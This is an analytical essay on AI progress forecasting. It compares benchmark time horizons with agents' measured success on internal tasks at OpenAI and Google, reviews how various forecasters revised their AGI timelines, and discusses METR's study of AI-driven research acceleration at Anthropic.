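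Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People can save a lot of time on tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of days, even though the display adds little to the project.

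Even the estimates of value may be too high. The respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the groups and the questions were different. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave the highest estimates, and concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

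These studies suggest that AI now helps technical workers more than it did in early 2025. They don't show that the benefit has grown as fast as benchmark scores, because the 2025 trial is out of date and the later estimates are biased, probably in opposite directions.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well AI does real tasks inside their companies. In November 2026, Naam compared these figures with horizons estimated from ECI. For the same models, the ECI estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. Horizons from the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times either company's.

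Naam also compared the 26.7-hour estimate for September's best model with his own estimates for OpenAI and Google. It was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer measures of how well scores carry over, because the larger ratios compare one model's benchmark results with another model's daily work.

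Naam takes his figure for Google from the Gemini 4 Argon model card and his figure for OpenAI from OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). The post estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them in the course of their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that an agent succeeds if it completes the task without human intervention. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need.

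Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates gives a rough check on Naam's estimate. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
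| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but this estimate depends heavily on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If agents had completed 30% of the longest tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would rise to 36 minutes. At 40%, it would drop to two minutes. Better performance on long tasks can shorten the estimated 80% horizon, which makes no sense for a measure of ability. The 50% horizon is much more stable, ranging from 1.8 to 2.4 hours in the same two cases.

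Success rates also varied widely between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, at 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The rates were lower for launching training runs (35%), building environments to train and test models (29%), and writing the software that runs finished models (25%). Some types of work may involve longer tasks than others, so the differences may not all reflect how hard the work is for AI. Still, a forecaster who knew only a model's score on a programming benchmark would probably not have expected it to fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one kind of programming.

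Even these tasks are tidier than research as a whole, because they include only what researchers chose to give to agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier report in which OpenAI sorted agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents rarely did high-level planning. If they would do badly at it, their success rates across all research would be lower than the published ones.

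### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may be the wrong index. The objection is strong against the ratios of 133 and 177, which rest on a 26.7-hour estimate extrapolated beyond METR's reliable measurements. It is weaker against the smaller ratios. If OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, close to the six hours that METR's trend gives for September. A large gap remains even without ECI, because METR's 80% horizon from May, 3.1 hours, is already about 15 times as long as the 12-minute internal horizon.

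Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so those two companies' figures would underestimate what the best AI can do at work. But such a lead can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. The objection would matter more if the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work were also smaller for Anthropic's models. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether it is.

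The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR's tasks mostly exclude such cases because METR uses tasks that people have completed. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% of them. Leaving out the impossible tasks would then raise the 80% horizon in the table from 16 minutes to 44. If 10% were impossible, it would rise to 26 minutes. Neither increase is large enough to explain a ratio of 33, which would require the horizon to rise to several hours.

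METR's and OpenAI's task times may also not be comparable, because METR generally timed people who were new to the code they were working on, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's systems. If OpenAI's estimates assume that knowledge, a task listed at one hour might take METR's workers two or three. If they took twice as long, and 10% of the tasks were impossible, the ratio would fall from 33 to about 10.

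OpenAI's definition of success is also stricter than the benchmarks' in one way, because a task counts as a failure if a researcher has to answer one question along the way, even if the agent does six hours of work and saves the researcher most of that time. The definition is looser in another way, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes, which researchers told OpenAI can take a lot of effort to correct. If OpenAI's estimates miss some of those mistakes, the real success rates are lower.

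Agents can therefore be useful even if they rarely succeed without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in a small internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The horizon matters more for forecasts of AI that does research without people, since nobody would be there to help an agent that got stuck.

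### Where scores do carry over

High scores are most informative about real work that has the same structure as the test, such as moving a large program from one programming language to another. The old program defines what the new one must do, and engineers can compare the two by running them, much as in MirrorCode. Google says that agents based on Argon are helping it move projects of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, a newer language that prevents many common errors. It is unclear from this how much of the work people did, and Google has an interest in making its model look useful. But a model that could only pass tests would be of little help with a project that size.

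In another example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI agents write a compiler for the C language, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The rules of C define what a compiler must do, so the agents had an unusually exact target. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped when attempts to make the compiler more efficient kept introducing bugs. The agents made a lot of progress on a real piece of software, but had trouble where improving one part could break another.

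The 68 open Erdős problems test AI on real mathematical work, and Astra solved two of them. Each solution is useful in itself, so its value doesn't depend on whether the skill carries over to other tasks. Two solutions are enough to show that Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath reflected more than leaked answers or familiarity with the format.

A 3% success rate is probably too low as a guide to mathematical research in general, because the set contains only problems that had resisted earlier attempts, while most research includes many smaller steps that a competent specialist can complete. In another respect the rate is too high, because mathematicians had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely. Epoch AI found it hard to produce such questions for another of its benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Burnham says AI is not very good at finding unsolved problems that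 are interesting and have solutions a computer can check.

Coding agents are also useful on many tasks that don't look much like benchmark problems. Burnham admits that this may be because companies train their models on far more kinds of tasks than they reveal. The reason matters a lot for forecasting, though it hardly matters to people who just want to use the agents. If agents succeed because companies have trained them on similar tasks, progress in a new area will have to wait until a company builds training tasks for it. If skills instead transfer between different kinds of tasks, progress in programming could soon extend to work that nobody has trained the models to do.

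### How large a discount to apply

How much to discount benchmark scores depends on how closely the work resembles the test. Scores need little adjustment for software with a complete specification and a quick way to check the result, but OpenAI's data support a large discount for the mix of tasks that researchers give to agents.

At 50% success, the implied horizon for work inside OpenAI was about 2.2 hours in October. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, about five times as long. The real gap is probably larger, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. At 80% success, Naam's figures imply dividing the benchmark horizon by about 33. Allowing for some impossible tasks and for researchers' knowledge of their own systems could reduce this to about 10. Dividing by 10 to 30 is therefore reasonable at 80% success, but this range is based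 on only two companies and on a horizon that is hard to estimate.

A forecaster can convert these discounts into delays. Dividing a horizon by 10 sets it back 3.3 doublings, and dividing it by 30 sets it back 4.9. If horizons double every four months, the delay is 13 to 20 months, so a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks at 80% success in April 2028 would move to between May and December 2029. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is 23 to 34 months, and a forecast of September 2029 would move to between August 2031 and July 2032.

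These delays apply only if the gap between benchmarks and real work stays the same size. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The figures in the table support his argument at 80% success, where the horizon rose by only about a quarter in seven months. But at 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent trend of doubling about every four months.

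Part of either change may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures overstate the progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, but understate it if they began assigning more ambitious ones.

The forecast depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Extending the 50% trend from the table puts unaided month-long research tasks at about mid-2029, while extending the 80% trend puts them at about 2041. The later date deserves little weight, because changing one success rate by five percentage points can more than double the 80% horizon it starts from. The earlier date is more stable, but an agent that fails half the time still needs someone to find its failures. There is no sign at either success rate that performance on real work is catching up with performance on benchmarks.

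## How forecasters have responded to solved benchmarks

### A better model and a longer timeline

GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was about three hours, more than four times as long as o1's eight months earlier. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt still lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. When a reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, he replied that most of the change came from the year's developments as a whole.

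At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought progress might become very fast as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In that scenario, the best model might have had a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, but that was still too slow for the scenario.

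Greenblatt's revision for 2029 amounts to a likelihood ratio of 0.53, and his revision for 2033 to one of 0.82. The 2029 forecast changed more because it depended more on the fast scenario. He saw a reasonable case for raising his 2033 figure, since another year of rapid growth made the trend more likely to last, but he thought the disappointment outweighed it.

Most of the time in his forecast comes after the stage METR's benchmark can measure. He calculated that if horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He allowed roughly two more years for AI to take over all research engineering, then three to 18 months for the rest of AI research, which put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. Even if AI had progressed much faster on the benchmark, it would still have had to complete the later stages.

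AI improved faster over the next nine months than Greenblatt had expected. If the 50% time horizon had doubled every 170 days from three hours, it would have reached about nine hours in May 2026, but METR's estimate for Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours. His revision in August 2025 was still reasonable, because a prediction based on the fast scenario had turned out to be wrong.

### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates twice

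The AI Futures Project's forecasters first moved their dates later and then earlier. The table shows their median dates for two milestones, the Automated Coder and AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
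| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project named its scenario AI 2027 after the year it thought most likely, which was earlier than its forecasters' medians. A distribution with a long tail of late dates can peak in 2027 and have a median of 2028 or 2031. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers missed this distinction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, for example, reported that the group had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the 2030s. The article compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the result of a new model run that used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's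 median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

The group's dates moved later in 2025, but only partly because of AI's performance. Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and he largely agreed with Greenblatt's reasoning. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July after correcting the group's forecasting model and learning that AI had slowed the developers in METR's trial. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. AI kept setting benchmark records while Lifland's view of the remaining work changed.

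In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates earlier, citing METR's revised task set, results for three new models and a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

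In a simple extrapolation from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the best then on record, the faster doubling time brings the date of a three-year horizon forward by 18 months. Lowering the required horizon to one year brings the date forward another six months. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by only about a year and a half, probably because the full forecasting model already assumed that growth would speed up. Even so, his impression of a single AI model may have accounted for several months of the change.

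The group also pointed to coding agents' success outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. But the longer horizons, Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 and the sales probably all reflect the same improvement in programming, so they shouldn't count as three separate surprises.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, describes how quickly opinion changed more widely. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, and two months later said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks agents had become reliable enough at each step that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself. Steady improvement can cause a sudden change like this in how useful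 AI is, so the change doesn't show that research sped up just as suddenly. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows fairly steady growth over the period.

By August the medians were about half a year earlier again. The group's estimate of actual progress had risen from roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027 to 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made every forecast conditional on companies developing AI as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had not treated possible government slowdowns consistently, so some of the difference may come from this new condition. The group made a larger revision in November, after METR's study of Anthropic.

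The forecasters also disagree much more about how late the Automated Coder could arrive than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gives it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland allows for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He made the same allowances in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thinks his date looks more accurate than the model's.

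### Why Metaculus moved the other way

The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved later even as AI kept solving benchmarks. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, it was 23 August 2028, a date 16 months later than before.

Other benchmarks, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, had so little effect because they are not among the criteria. A single system must handle the college entrance mathematics and the Atari game, resolve ambiguous pronouns in the Winograd Schema Challenge, and pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person.

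Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained in February 2026. But he credited the other three results to three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest part because the judges are trying to catch the machine out. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play in June 2026, so the Atari game may no longer be much of an obstacle. The date the question resolves may depend on when someone runs all four tests on one system.

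The passage of time explains much of why the median moved later instead of staying where it was, a shift the criteria don't explain. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by April 2027. Interpolating between those dates gives about 36% by late July 2026. No arrival had been announced by then, so the other 64% had to be scaled up to 100%. That alone would move the median to the date when the original forecast reached 68%, which is 36% plus half of the remaining 64%. The original upper quartile was June 2030, so the forecast reached 68% sometime in 2029.

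A forecaster who had learned only that weakly general AI had not yet arrived should therefore have moved their median to 2029. The actual median was August 2028, which suggests that other news led forecasters to expect it sooner. This is only a rough check, because the site combines many people's forecasts and some may not have been updated for months.

Metaculus's forecast for a more demanding AI moved earlier, unlike its forecast for the weaker question. In October 2025 the weaker question's page linked to a forecast of June 2033 for the "first general AI system". The forecast was February 2033 in June 2026, and the median was October 2032 a month later. Little of this forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed, so the passage of time had less effect on it.

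### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). In the survey, a commercial system counts as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

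The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The headline date of 2050 makes the experts sound more confident than they are, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

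The same panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Within three weeks, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, nearly the level forecast for the end of the year.

The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 will take nearly three years. Horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but this one would be abrupt. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies doublings of about 15 months, still about twice as long as the seven-month trend.

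An earlier survey made a similar error. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The jump looks larger in percentages than it was, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post points out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the best score rose fivefold, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. The experts were still wrong by years, though one or two lucky answers could have greatly changed the size of their error.

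Both groups had also been too cautious in the institute's 2022 tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The panel raised its expectations of AI somewhat between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times changed their answer by no more than one level.

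### Who was nearer the mark

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated the pace, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

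Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but still too low on two benchmarks. In 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his account the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast that METR's 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track. He blames his misses partly on assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might not last.

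Researchers' forecasts were even further off for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

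Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion that July. Even AI 2027, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts overall, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

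His verdict on company leaders is more debatable. He suggests that if they say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades prominent predictions, counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year.

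The disagreement is partly about scoring. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but as only slightly optimistic under Todd's rule. The ledger is also biased toward the most attention-grabbing claims, and its five results are too few to rank anyone. Anthropic's official forecast, as described by Redwood Research, is a better test of the leaders. The company expects AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If the leaders are only slightly optimistic, such a system should exist by about 2028.

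Todd also found that he and most other forecasters were about right to expect little visible effect from AI on GDP and employment by now. That was an easy prediction, so they deserve limited credit for it. But it shows that forecasters can be wrong by years about benchmarks without making the same mistake about the economy.

### Whether AGI dates are too late as well

Todd's results show that experts underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks. That error is evidence that they also underestimate progress towards AGI only if both errors would have the same cause, and few forecasters say whether theirs would.

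An expert may have underestimated what AI could already do or how fast it would improve. If the expert's knowledge of AI was a year out of date, correcting it moves an AGI forecast from 2050 to 2049. If all progress is 1.5 times as fast as the expert assumed, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to 16, and the forecast moves to 2042.

The panel's forecasts that proved wrong soonest are mostly evidence that it started from an outdated baseline. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks jumped within weeks of the forecasts, and a change that quick is weak evidence about growth over several years. Todd's error on FrontierMath grew over more than a year, so it is better evidence that he underestimated the speed of progress. If the recent trend continues, the experts' date for an eight-hour time horizon is also better evidence that they did. But these errors concern mathematics and programming,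 while the institute's definition of AGI covers every desk job.

Comparing the institute's two groups provides a rough test of whether people with low benchmark forecasts usually give late AGI dates. If they did, superforecasters should expect AGI later than experts do, since Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more. But their median date is three years earlier. The difference is small and the groups' membership changes between surveys, but the result suggests that many people don't derive their AGI date from their benchmark forecasts. If so, an error in one is weaker evidence of an error in the other.

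Lifland is one of the few forecasters to have explicitly linked benchmark progress to his AGI timeline. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and that his median forecast for AGI was now about 2050. It had been 2060 the year before. If his April 2026 estimate of about mid-2033 is right, his 2022 revision was in the right direction but much too small. In 2025 he lengthened his timeline when he learned more about the work left after the benchmarks are solved, which suggests that forecasters shouldn't automatically shorten their timelines when a benchmark is solved.

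In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By August, she judged that it was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that this should not automatically raise her probability of more extreme events, because she had chosen milestones partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

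Her results fit that explanation. AI was far ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly in line with them in video and logistics. It had earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, but she found no clear public example of it organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and she thought it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding.

The panel's median of 2050 is probably somewhat late, because the experts' forecasts imply a slowdown, and the tasks METR can measure show little sign of one. The experts' record on benchmarks isn't enough to estimate how late it is. The institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. If those forecasters expect AGI sooner than the rest of the panel, that would be a better reason to choose an earlier date than the size of everyone else's errors.

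## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Rising scores can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because more chips, more staff or better methods would raise them too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the faster growth of task horizons as evidence that AI improvement is accelerating, but faster growth alone doesn't show what is causing it.

An earlier acceleration came from a new method. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several straight and accelerating trends to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch attributes this to reasoning models. When those models first appeared in 2024, AI agents were too weak to help much with research.

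More computing power can have a similar effect. When Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend in spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model cost about five times as much as earlier ones, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A jump in size brings later progress forward, but a company can't keep making jumps that big. Todd also thought the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might just have caught up. To separate AI's contribution from these causes, researchers need data that companies usually keep secret.

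### One worker's speed-up and a company's pace

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) asked what this implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so research output need not have grown eightfold. Kwa still concluded, under every economic model he tried, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His result assumes that code written with AI is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him.

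To see how much that assumption matters, suppose a researcher's output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, useful code rises only fourfold, and output doubles.

Overall progress at a company speeds up less than its researchers' work does, because experiments still need computing power and some progress comes from training models with more of it, not from better methods. Suppose the pace of research depends equally on researchers' output and on computing power for experiments, and that this computing power stays fixed. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. If better methods provide half of the company's progress and larger training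 runs the other half, overall progress is 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5, or about 1.3 times as fast as before. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, researchers would need an uplift of almost six.

These weights are invented, but they show how employees can report large gains while their company speeds up much less. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the weights above, a 12-fold productivity gain would make the company 2.2 times as fast.

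Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

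From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

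Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, measures of how efficient its algorithms had become, and forecasts for a future model. METR could also see how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents and how much code its research teams produced. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and worked closely with the two it believed knew most about measuring the acceleration. The interviews did not cover some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

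METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about how to interpret the scores. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, but some disagreed.

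Bot Mutiny reports that the AECI estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

Scores from unreleased models are important to the result. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, acknowledges that scores from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

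Part of the measured acceleration may have been a one-off gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. Such fits can depend heavily on where the change in slope is placed, as Anthropic's own estimates in April show. Its models improved 1.86 times as fast after the change if it is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6.

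### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute was already growing during the earlier period, so continued growth at the same rate wouldn't explain faster progress. Suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year, and each quadrupling adds five points to its index score. For compute to add ten points a year instead, it would have to grow sixteenfold each year.

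This finding makes it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to the size of Mythos. But it covers only training compute, and Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more researchers, running more experiments or improving its training data.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The calculation starts from the extra speed, so a pace of 1.9 times the old one counts as an increase of 0.9:

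AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + share due to AI × (overall acceleration − 1)

METR's figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is where other forecasters get their figure of 1.7. This means AI's help would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast if nothing else had changed. The table shows how the result depends on both inputs.

| Overall acceleration | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
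|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main AECI estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The AI systems mostly work as assistants. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but that they saw "signs of life" that it might soon. So even if AI speeds up research a lot, that doesn't mean it can do the research without people.

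The most serious challenge to the 80% figure is a response to METR's study by the blogger nostalgebraist (2024), posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. On the public Epoch index, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic didn't speed up until late 2025, when its rate of progress also roughly doubled and then stayed about the same. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. Few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, so a similar one at Anthropic isn't strong evidence that agents caused it.

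If AI agents were the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up again, because its researchers use agents too. There is little sign that it did. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than the industry's best ECI score has since 2024. This comparison is rough because the two indices may have different scales. Anthropic may also have used agents more effectively than OpenAI.

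METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not, including detailed records of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. If a new training method caused most of it and AI only 20%, the acceleration attributable to AI would be 1.18.

### Redactions and other limits

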